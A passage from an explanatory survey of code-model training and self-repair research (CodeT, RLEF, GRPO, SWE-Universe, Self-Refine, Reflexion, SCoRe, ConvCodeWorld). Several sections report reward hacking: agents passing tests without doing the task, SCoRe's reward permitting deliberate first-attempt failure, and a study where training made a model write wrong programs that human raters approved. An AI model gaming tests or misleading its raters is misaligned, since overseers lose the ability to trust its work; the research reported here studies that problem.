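One HumanEval task asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 programs passed 218 of the generated tests, for a score of 13,298 (61 × 218). Another group of 30 programs passed 226 tests but mishandled numbers exactly equal to the threshold. Ranking the groups by tests passed alone would have wrongly selected this second group, but it scored only 6,780 (30 × 226).

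With the strongest Codex model of the time, CodeT raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. AlphaCode's grouping method, which ignores expected outputs, reached only 55.1%, so the model's guesses at those outputs were useful even though many were wrong. The gain was much smaller on contest problems, from 0.7% to 2.1%. Test quality made a large difference. InCoder, a weaker model, improved its pass@1 on MBPP from 34.4% to 50.3% when it used tests written by the strongest Codex model instead of its own.

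The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with one another, which fails when the model consistently misreads the task. For example, one task asks for a list to be sorted in ascending or descending order depending on the sum of its first and last values, but the programs in the top-ranked group summed the whole list. Similarly, if most of a model's programs for the sum task overlooked the word "positive", many of its tests might too, and the two would confirm each other. With one of the weaker Codex models, CodeT ranked another group first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though a correct program was available. The researchers traced about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missing corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task. CodeT remains a standard point of comparison, including in *Inference-Time Code Selection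 via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

### Learning to use feedback between attempts

CodeRL and RLTF gave the model test results mainly as a number during training. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to read the error message and change the code, as a programmer does. In their method, Meta's *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), each training example is a short conversation.

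1. The model reads a contest problem and writes a program.
2. Software runs the program on the visible tests. If one fails, the failed cases and any error messages go into the conversation, and the model writes another program. It has three attempts in all.
3. When a program passes the visible tests, or the attempts run out, the final program also runs on the hidden tests. The reward is +1 if it passes everything and −1 if it does not.

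The model loses a further 0.2 for any reply without valid code, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original model. The tests behind the comments between attempts are separate from those that decide the reward, because the comments reveal expected outputs. If the same tests did both, a model could earn reward by copying those outputs into its next program.

The researchers trained two Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 problems from CodeContests, the dataset DeepMind built for AlphaCode. For each of 165 new problems, they then compared writing three independent programs with writing three in sequence, with test feedback in between.

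| Model | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Without this training, feedback barely helped. The smaller Llama model and GPT-4o did slightly better with independent attempts than with feedback, and the untrained Llama models often repeated the same program after being told it had failed. After training, feedback added about ten points for the larger Llama model and six for the smaller. The smaller model became worse at independent attempts, so its improvement came entirely from successive attempts with feedback.

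The researchers also tested whether the models had learned only to make a second program differ from the first. They replaced the feedback with test results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, much as the ILF researchers had shuffled their human explanations. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors and were less likely to solve a problem in one conversation, but the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. The models had therefore learned to use the content of the feedback, although trying varied programs explains part of the gain.

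Imitation did not teach the same skill. When Gehring and colleagues trained the larger model on conversations that it had ended with a correct program, its score on the new problems stayed at about 27%. Reinforcement learning on single programs, without the conversation, raised the score to 32.9% when the model later received feedback. The ability also carried over to easier exercises. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the larger model's score with feedback rose from 75.0% to 80.4%.

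RLEF reduced the need for heavy sampling more than it extended what the models could do. With a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, the larger model's solve rate rose from 50.3% to 54.5%, a much smaller gain than with three programs. The tasks were also all single programs that came with tests, while most software work isn't limited to a single program and doesn't come with tests.

### Group-relative scoring after DeepSeek-R1

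Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) write in *CODERL+* that early reinforcement learning on code brought gains too modest to make it a compelling alternative to imitation. They say this changed with DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 combined an efficient training algorithm with long written reasoning before each answer. The approach became known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For code, the reward is usually 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

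The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced earlier for a mathematics model. RLEF used an older algorithm that trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, so that an attempt can be judged against the prediction. GRPO dispenses with this network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt is judged against the others. With *G* attempts and rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G, attempt *i* receives the score

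$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Jiang and colleagues use eight attempts per problem. If two of the eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A passing attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failing one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less so. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes gradual.

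| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Score of a passing attempt | Score of a failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the tests. The same happens when all eight pass. Problems are useful only while the model sometimes but not always solves them, so developers work to find such problems. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only attempts with nonzero scores and updates the model once enough have accumulated.

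Rare successes receive the largest scores, which helps a model learn from a hard problem it has just managed to solve but also magnifies the effect of false positives. If seven attempts fail and the eighth is a wrong program that passes because the tests are incomplete, that program scores +2.65, the highest score possible in a group of eight. This is most likely on hard problems because correct programs are rare there.

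GRPO also gives up the fine-grained feedback that CodeRL and RLTF were designed to provide. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns the same value to every token in an answer, and that developers compensate by sampling many more answers per problem. A good line in a failing program loses probability along with the bad ones, but over many attempts it should also appear in passing programs and regain what it lost.

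There is some evidence that training on pass or fail results alone teaches models less about code than their scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues asked models to work out the final value of every variable in a program. Training on test results improved their accuracy by only about 4%, and both the original and the trained model lost track of variables that changed inside a loop. The researchers then added a training exercise in which the model predicted the final values of variables in its own failed programs, with a reward equal to the share it got right. Average pass@1 rose by a relative 4.6% over the other training methods they compared. The exercise needs no new data, since running the failed programs already produces the answers.

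### Building tasks from pull requests

Contest problems come with tests, but the problems are short and self-contained. To train coding agents on larger projects, developers needed many realistic tasks that software could grade. They found these tasks in pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit to a project for approval. A pull request often refers to an issue, such as a bug report, and often contains both the fix and new tests for it. The issue can serve as the task description and the test results as the reward.

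Early collections were small. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offers 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. The main obstacle to building larger ones was getting each old version of a project to run with the right libraries and settings. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Qwen Team gave this work to an agent.

1. The team collects pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub and removes any that overlap with known benchmarks.
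2. A language model splits each change into a fix and its tests. The team drops pull requests without tests.
3. The agent starts from the project as it was before the fix, adds the new tests and installs what the project needs to run.
4. The agent writes a script that reports success or failure. The script can run the project's own tests or new ones written by the agent.
5. Software runs the script twice. It must fail on the old version and pass once the fix is in place. If it doesn't, the agent tries again.

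Letting the agent retry raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

A script can pass the fifth step without running anything if it tells the two versions apart by searching the source files for a line that the fix added. Such a script would reject a correct repair written in different words and accept a broken one that happened to contain the line. The team therefore had a language model inspect each script and reject those that only searched the text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that told the two versions apart in 85.0% of cases, and scripts that did so and also passed the inspection in 77.8%.

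The team narrowed 33.3 million pull requests to about a million candidates and ended with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 projects. Only about a quarter were in Python, the language of most earlier collections.

The before-and-after check shows that the tests detect the bug and accept one particular fix, but not that they match the issue as written. *SWE-Universe* reports ambiguous descriptions and tests that do not fit them. *The Verification Horizon* gives more specific examples, including descriptions that are only a few words long or refer to private conversations, and tests that require a spelling mistake the original programmer made. An agent that sees only the issue could meet every requirement in it and still fail the tests.

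### How developers describe their use of these rewards

The Qwen Team used the tasks for both imitation and reinforcement learning. For imitation, an existing Qwen model attempted the tasks, and the team kept about 500,000 attempts that passed the tests and a further quality filter. Training a smaller model on these attempts raised its score from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must resolve real issues and the projects' tests grade the results. On the SWE-bench version covering several programming languages, the score rose from about 31% to over 46%.

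For reinforcement learning, the team used the script's result directly as the reward. They first removed tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved, then allowed up to 200 steps per attempt. A model with 30 billion parameters improved from about 32% to 42% on the multilingual benchmark. The team also applied the method to its flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. They gave no score for the same model without the method, so the contribution of these tasks is unknown.

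Later work by the team changed how it treated tasks that a model never solves. *The Verification Horizon* found that unclear descriptions and mismatched tests were much more common among these tasks, which can look merely difficult. An agent now reads each task, explores the project and judges whether the description is clear and the tests fit it. Reinforcement learning on the tasks that passed this check gave better results on two SWE-bench variants and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The filter makes mistakes, and an earlier version agreed with human labels about 79% of the time.

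Other companies have published less. According to *SWE-Universe*, DeepSeek-V3.2 relies on the same before-and-after check, and companies have built collections of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tasks without disclosing the technical details. The Qwen Team call such tasks a major source of synthetic training data for code, citing reports on the Kimi and GLM-5 models and from the code-editor company Cursor. They also say the test result is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for this work, although their own agents found ways to earn it without doing the task.

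### What a passing run establishes

A passing test run means that the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs, within the time allowed and on the machine that ran it. How far this carries over to other inputs depends on how the tests were chosen.

A program that gives wrong answers on 1% of possible inputs has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests drawn at random from those inputs. That chance is 89% with 12 tests and 13% with 204, which are roughly the average numbers of tests per problem in CodeContests before and after DeepMind expanded it. The expansion, along with the removal of poorly tested problems, cut the estimated share of wrong programs among accepted ones from 62% to 4%.

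In practice, people choose tests rather than sampling them at random. They often rely on the same understanding of the task that shaped the description, so cases they overlook tend to be missing from every test. DeepMind made its extra tests by altering existing inputs, for instance by changing a number or swapping characters. The researchers ran 30 accepted human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which they used as the expected answer. This method finds cases the test writers missed, provided the accepted solutions handle them correctly.

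Even so, tests that check only the returned value would never reveal that the sum function reorders the caller's list. And no finite number of tests can cover every input to a function that accepts lists of any length. Ruling out every wrong answer requires a proof about the program, which in turn requires an exact statement of what the program should do.

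## Models that review and repair their own code, 2023 to 2026

RLEF used training to make models better at revising code after a failed test. In 2023, several research groups had tried to get useful revisions through prompts alone, by asking a model to review its own program and then improve it. Researchers use the term self-reflection both when the model rereads its program with only the task description and when it also sees results from running the program, such as an error message or a failed test. A model that only rereads has to work out whether anything is wrong before it can fix it, while a failed test shows that the program has an error, provided the test is correct.

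### Review without outside information

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model do all the work without running any code.

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The same model comments on the answer. Examples in the prompt encourage comments that point to a particular passage and propose a particular change.
3. The model rewrites the answer, with all the earlier drafts and comments in its prompt.

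The second and third steps repeat up to four times. In one example, a function adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. The model generates feedback that the loop is slow and recommends the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, then rewrites the function in one line using the formula. The new function is much faster but not quite equivalent. For *n* = −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. This may not matter, because negative numbers are outside the task, but a method that never runs the code has no direct way to detect such a change.

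Two of the seven tasks in the study involved code. One was to make programs faster and the other was to make them more readable, so neither tested fixing wrong programs. With GPT-4, the share of programs successfully sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Specific comments helped ChatGPT a little. It sped up 27.5% of programs with them, 26.0% with generic advice to improve efficiency, and 24.8% when it revised without any comment.

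The method added almost nothing on school mathematics problems, where GPT-4's score went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of these problems wrong at first, yet commented "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points. To correct an answer, a model must first decide whether it contains an error, and the models were bad at this. A model asked to make code faster or clearer can skip that decision, because the request implies that there is something to improve.

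### Reflexion and tests written by the model

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes up to six tests with expected outputs for its own code, and software runs the program on them. If a test fails, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which stays in the prompt for the next attempt. The model keeps revising until the program passes. CodeT had also used self-written tests, but only to choose among finished programs.

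With GPT-4, Reflexion raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered it on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the model's own tests. Among programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. A false positive ends the loop, and Reflexion submits the wrong program. The researchers consider false negatives, which are correct programs that fail a test, less harmful because the model may identify the test as faulty and leave the program unchanged. False negatives were common on MBPP, where 59% of the programs that failed a self-written test were correct.

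A further experiment separated the tests from the written reflection, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust.

| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not detect when a program was finished, so it kept editing and broke correct programs. Test failures alone did not help either, which suggests that the model needed to identify the cause of a failure before changing the code. Each step in the table amounts to only four problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

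### Explaining the code line by line

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, a language model looks for bugs by explaining its own code, much as programmers sometimes explain theirs aloud, line by line, to a rubber duck. The model writes a program, explains what it does, compares the explanation with the task and decides whether to revise. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs take three or fewer. If tests are available, the prompt also includes their results. In another version, the model writes out step by step how the program would process a sample input. This trace is the model's own prediction, so it can be wrong.

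One task asked for a database query listing the countries where English and French are official languages. The model's first query listed countries where both languages are spoken. The model then explained the query, compared the explanation with the question, and added the missing condition that the languages be official. This set of database questions had no tests. The system ran each query and showed the model part of the result, but did not indicate whether the result was right. Explanation raised Codex's accuracy on the set from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-4's only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

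For Python, the researchers compared the method with and without test runs. The table shows the best score among the types of feedback they tried.

| Task and model | First attempt | Review without running tests | Review with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| C++ to Python, Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
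| C++ to Python, GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| C++ to Python, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.4% | 90.4% |

GPT-4 made a little under half of its gain on MBPP without running any tests, but nearly all of its gain on the translation task depended on running them. The MBPP result is more informative because the prompts included one test per problem and kept the other two hidden, whereas the translation prompts included all ten tests used for grading.

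Much of the benefit of running a test came from learning whether the program was correct. GPT-4 scored 78.8% on MBPP when the researchers used the visible test only to tell it whether its program was right or wrong, and 80.6% when they also gave it the details of the failure.

### Why a misreading can survive review

The sum task shows where these methods can fail. If the model takes "positive" as a description of the numbers it will receive, rather than as an instruction to ignore the others, it writes the faulty program.

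When a model reviews its own program without outside information, it has the same description and weights as when it wrote the program. Asking it to check again changes the wording of the prompt but adds no evidence that the user meant the other reading, so the model may well judge the program correct.

Self-written tests can contain the same mistake, as they could with CodeT. In Reflexion, the faulty program would pass a test on a list such as [4, 1, 3, 2], and the loop would end. A test with a negative number might not help either, because the model could write -2 as the expected output for [-5, 1, 2, 3], and a correct program would then fail.

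Line-by-line explanation is more likely to reveal the error. "Sorts the list and adds the first three items" leaves out the word "positive", much as the first database query left out "official", and the model might notice the omission when it compares the explanation with the task description. But the model could also explain the code as "adds the three lowest positive numbers", repeating the description instead of saying what the code does. The code would fail a test written by someone who understood the task, with an expected answer of 6 for [-5, 1, 2, 3].

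### The cost of repair

Repair uses extra calls to the model, which could instead write new programs from scratch. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked which was the better use of a fixed budget. If a model writes *n* first programs and *m* repairs for each, the budget is

$$k=n+n\times m$$

programs, so the researchers compared the result with pass@k for *k* independent programs. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from HumanEval and APPS. The loop had access to all the tests, a favourable condition for repair, and the model explained each failure before attempting a fix.

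On APPS, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten programs and one repair each than with 20 independent programs. With two programs and ten repairs each, it did 3% worse than with 22 independent ones. Its largest gain was 8%, while GPT-3.5 gained only marginally, and only when it started from many programs. More first attempts make it more likely that at least one is close to correct, and repeated repairs rarely made up for a bad first attempt. The overall pattern was the same when tokens were counted instead of programs, to include the explanations.

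The Self-Debug researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion. On the database questions, debugging a single program was as accurate as choosing from 16 samples. But those questions had no tests, so the system chose the most common result among the 16. Olausson and colleagues instead counted a set of samples as successful if any program passed the tests, which makes extra samples more valuable and repair harder to justify for the computation it uses.

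The researchers suspected that poor explanations of failures were limiting repair. A weaker model did better when a stronger model explained its failures than when it used its own explanations or drew independent samples. The researchers then recruited 16 people to comment on 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two per program. GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each human comment and 25 from each comment it had written itself.

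| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's comments | Repairs that passed, human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Overall, human comments led to 1.58 times as many successful repairs as GPT-4's, and the relative advantage grew with difficulty. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People were also somewhat more likely to recommend a different overall approach, and they said they were unsure in seven comments, which GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 had the test failure as evidence that the program was wrong, so its problem was diagnosis.

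The participants received $15 each for about an hour, or roughly $3 per comment, much less than the $23 for an explanation and a repair in the ILF experiment. The study did not record how long each comment took, so it cannot show whether the extra repairs were worth the effort. The comparison was also small and used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Critic models, trained specifically to comment on code, are one attempt to improve the diagnosis without asking a person each time.

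### When review damages correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, made a broader case against unaided review. They tested models on school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and questions that require combining several facts, but not on code. A model answered each question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

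Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains, then removed the correct answers so that the model had to decide when to stop.

| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when correct | Two rounds, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
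| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy also fell for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and rewording the review prompt did not raise it. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The drop on everyday knowledge questions was large partly because the wrong options often sound relevant, and a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

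Simple arithmetic shows why review becomes harder to benefit from as models improve. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that review fixes, and *b* the share of correct answers that it breaks. The accuracy afterwards is

$$p' = p+(1-p)f-pb$$

Review raises accuracy only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *f* is the rate at which it fixes wrong answers, *b* is the rate at which it breaks correct ones, and *p* is the accuracy before review. At 50% accuracy, *f* has to be higher than *b*. At GPT-4's 95.5%, *f* must be about 21 times *b*. Stopping review once an answer is known to be correct sets *b* to zero, which is why the earlier studies could report only gains.

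Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from weak initial prompts. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using a list of concepts, but only the review prompt clearly said that it must use all of them. When the researchers put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model's first answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, and review lowered this to 75.1%. They say code efficiency is another requirement that belongs in the first prompt, so a fair test of the gains in code speed would ask for fast code from the start.

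These results don't rule out useful code repair. Huang and colleagues cite Self-Debug as a case where outside feedback works, and they call code execution a perfect verifier when the task clearly specifies the intended behaviour, for example with unit tests. This is true only to the extent that the tests cover the intended behaviour.

### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting might fail because models have had little practice at correcting themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* with a method called SCoRe. A Gemini model writes a program, is told that it might contain an error, and writes a second version. The instruction is the same whether or not the first program was correct. Tests provide the reward during training, but the model has no access to them when it later corrects itself.

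Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to miss the goal here. A model can earn full reward by learning to fix its mistakes, or by writing the best program it can and then leaving it alone. In the researchers' experiments on mathematics, models settled into leaving their answers alone. SCoRe counters this in two stages. It first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to what the original model would write, so that there are still mistakes to fix. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for improvement. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the test results of the two attempts, each 1 or 0, the second attempt earns

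$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, for example, the rewards are as follows.

| First program | Second program | Reward for second attempt | Total for both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 3 | 3 |
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

The large penalty in the last row discourages the model from breaking good code. But the totals also allow reward hacking, since a model could earn the most by getting the first program wrong on purpose. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this, and the results show little sign of it. On first attempts, the trained model solved only about two fewer HumanEval problems, and its accuracy on mathematics rose.

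The code model trained on MBPP and took its final test on HumanEval. The last two columns give shares of all 164 problems.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then fixed | Correct, then broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Imitating repairs | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

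SCoRe fixed about 25 of 78 wrong programs and broke about 5 of 86 correct ones. This is good evidence that training can make unaided review useful for code, although two-thirds of the wrong programs stayed wrong.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate corrections, using wrong programs paired with correct ones. It repaired programs written by another model almost as well as SCoRe did, at 59.8% against 60.6%, but made its own programs worse when it reviewed them. Training on a fixed collection of mistakes did not prepare it for the ones it would make itself, whereas SCoRe used new mistakes throughout training.

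Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can do similar checking in the text they write before answering. When their reward depends only on the final program, training favours any checking that helps that program pass. Their pass@1 scores include the benefit of successful checks but do not measure how often a check fixed a wrong draft or broke a correct one. Measuring that would require running the drafts in the reasoning as well as the final program.

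### Comparing kinds of feedback

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, measured how much different kinds of feedback help. Each model attempted 1,140 Python problems, with up to ten further turns to correct each program. The feedback combined compiler messages, results from some or all of the tests, and comments from a simulated novice or expert. GPT-4o wrote the novice comments, which mostly put the other feedback into words, and the expert comments, for which it could compare the program with a correct solution. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at any point.

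| Feedback between attempts | CodeLlama 7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | 21.8% | 46.0% | 50.8% |
| Compiler messages | 21.8% | 46.0% | 50.8% |
| Compiler and some tests | 22.9% | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| Compiler and all tests | 23.0% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Compiler, all tests and novice comments | 30.5% | 72.5% | 69.6% |
| Compiler and expert comments, no tests | 61.7% | 89.7% | 82.3% |
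| Compiler, all tests and expert comments | 55.2% | 92.5% | 86.2% |

Compiler messages made no difference for these three models. CodeLlama's first programs all compiled, so they produced no compiler errors. Test results helped the GPT models a lot but CodeLlama hardly at all. The novice comments did help CodeLlama, even though they largely restated the test results. Adding tests to expert comments made CodeLlama worse, possibly because weaker models struggle with long, complicated feedback.

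Expert comments had by far the largest effect. With them, a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 82.8% of the problems, slightly more than GPT-4o. But the simulated expert had a correct solution, which a real user asking for new code would not have. Han and colleagues checked that the comments did not give away the solution's code, but they could still reveal intentions that the description left unclear. For the sum task, a comment would probably mention the missing filter for positive numbers. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a typical user's comments would achieve.

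Training on one kind of feedback did not always help a model use other kinds. A version of the 6.7-billion-parameter model with extra training on test results and simple comments did better than the original when it received both, but generally solved fewer problems than the original when it received expert comments.

### Which errors a small model could fix

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, April 2026) examined repair in models small enough to run on a laptop. A general-purpose Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote a program, ran it on the benchmark's tests and had up to three chances to repair it using Python's error report. Averaged over five runs, the number of problems solved rose from 76.6 to 94.0 of 164 on HumanEval and from 255.8 to 286.2 of 427 on a cleaned version of MBPP.

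The gains depended heavily on the type of error. The ranges below cover the different combinations of models that McAndrews tried.

| Python error | Usual meaning | Fixed on HumanEval | Fixed on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxError | The code breaks Python's grammar | 100% (few cases) | 40% |
| NameError | The code uses an undefined name | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| TypeError | An operation receives the wrong kind of value | 33–67% | 22–67% |
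| AssertionError | The program runs but fails a test | 4–24% | 7–35% |

The error message for an undefined name gives the name and line number, which is almost enough information to fix the bug. But a wrong answer, like that of the faulty sum program, produces only a failed comparison. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar difference with RLTF.

The tests also protected programs that were already correct, because McAndrews made the loop stop as soon as a program passed. In one run without this rule, the Llama model broke 33 of the 76 programs it had initially got right. A code-specialised model of the same size broke 19 of 132.

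The stopping rule inflates the method's score because the same tests guided the repairs and graded the result. The study also compares a single attempt with up to four, and doesn't report how many problems four independent programs would have solved. Olausson and colleagues had shown that much of the gain from repair can disappear when it is compared with this baseline. The study therefore shows that the loop with tests beats a single attempt, but not that repair beats sampling again.

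More elaborate arrangements added little. An automated search over combinations of models and steps found one with a separate stage for diagnosing errors. It solved 98.2 problems on average, but the improvement over the simple loop was within the variation between runs. The specialised code model solved 133.6 problems without any repair, far more than any arrangement of general-purpose models. Seven HumanEval problems remained unsolved in every arrangement, with either kind of model. Five of these failures were wrong answers. In the other two, every model used the same undefined name in every run, even though the error report identified it.

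## Bugs that human raters miss, and critic models, 2024 to 2025

Most of the repair experiments began with a failed test, which showed that the program was wrong. People who rate code for RLHF often have to work out on their own whether a program is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes what happened when researchers trained a model to write programs that such raters were likely to approve.

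### Rewarding what raters check

The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder and trained it to imitate reference solutions to APPS problems. They did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people judged code. The raters mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They took the simplest tests to be the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often.

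To check this stand-in, they compared it with real ratings.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two simplest tests and a human rating | 0.59 |
| One human rating and another | 0.63 |
| All tests and a human rating | 0.49 |

The two simple tests predicted a person's rating almost as well as another person's rating did. They also predicted it better than the full set of about 34 tests per problem, which the researchers used to measure correctness.

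If most of the starting model's programs for the sum task overlooked the word "positive", the two simplest tests would be lists of only positive numbers, which the faulty program handles correctly.

### Ten minutes per program

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs written before and after this training. The researchers had hired 20 people and removed those who cheated or worked carelessly in a trial round. The raters had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and did not know which model had written it. They earned up to $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence.

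On 250 problems, the share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share of correct programs barely changed.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that raters approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both models got wrong. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Nine of the ten raters made more errors after the model's training, although with so few raters the increase was only just statistically significant by the usual threshold.

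The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the starting model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, the starting model's program was structured clearly enough that a rater could see from reading it that it did not handle one condition. The trained model's program for the same problem was harder to follow, so the rater wrote three tests, and it passed them all. But it passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests for that problem, while the starting model's program passed 58.1%.

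### Human weakness or thin tests

The paper's title refers to RLHF, but the reward for code used no human ratings, so the experiment is also evidence about training on too few tests. Rewarding success on simple inputs favours wrong programs that handle those inputs correctly, and people miss these programs when they also check with simple inputs.

A control run supports this reading. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for passing every APPS test, correctness improved, the false positive rate rose much less, and the raters' confidence matched the truth more closely. The harm therefore came largely from using only two tests in the reward.

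A reward model trained on real ratings might behave differently. Raters who value readable code would give some credit for clarity, which the two tests did not. But the model could also learn other weaknesses of the raters, such as trust in confident comments. The correlation of 0.59 makes the stand-in plausible but leaves about two-thirds of the variation in ratings unexplained.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found more basic problems in the study's software. In the second half of the study, a model answered questions about long stories. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model was never given the stories. The three fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and repeated one version of the training. Accuracy rose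 from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

The faults in the programming half were milder. The software cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The original researchers reply there that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, so cutting them is realistic.

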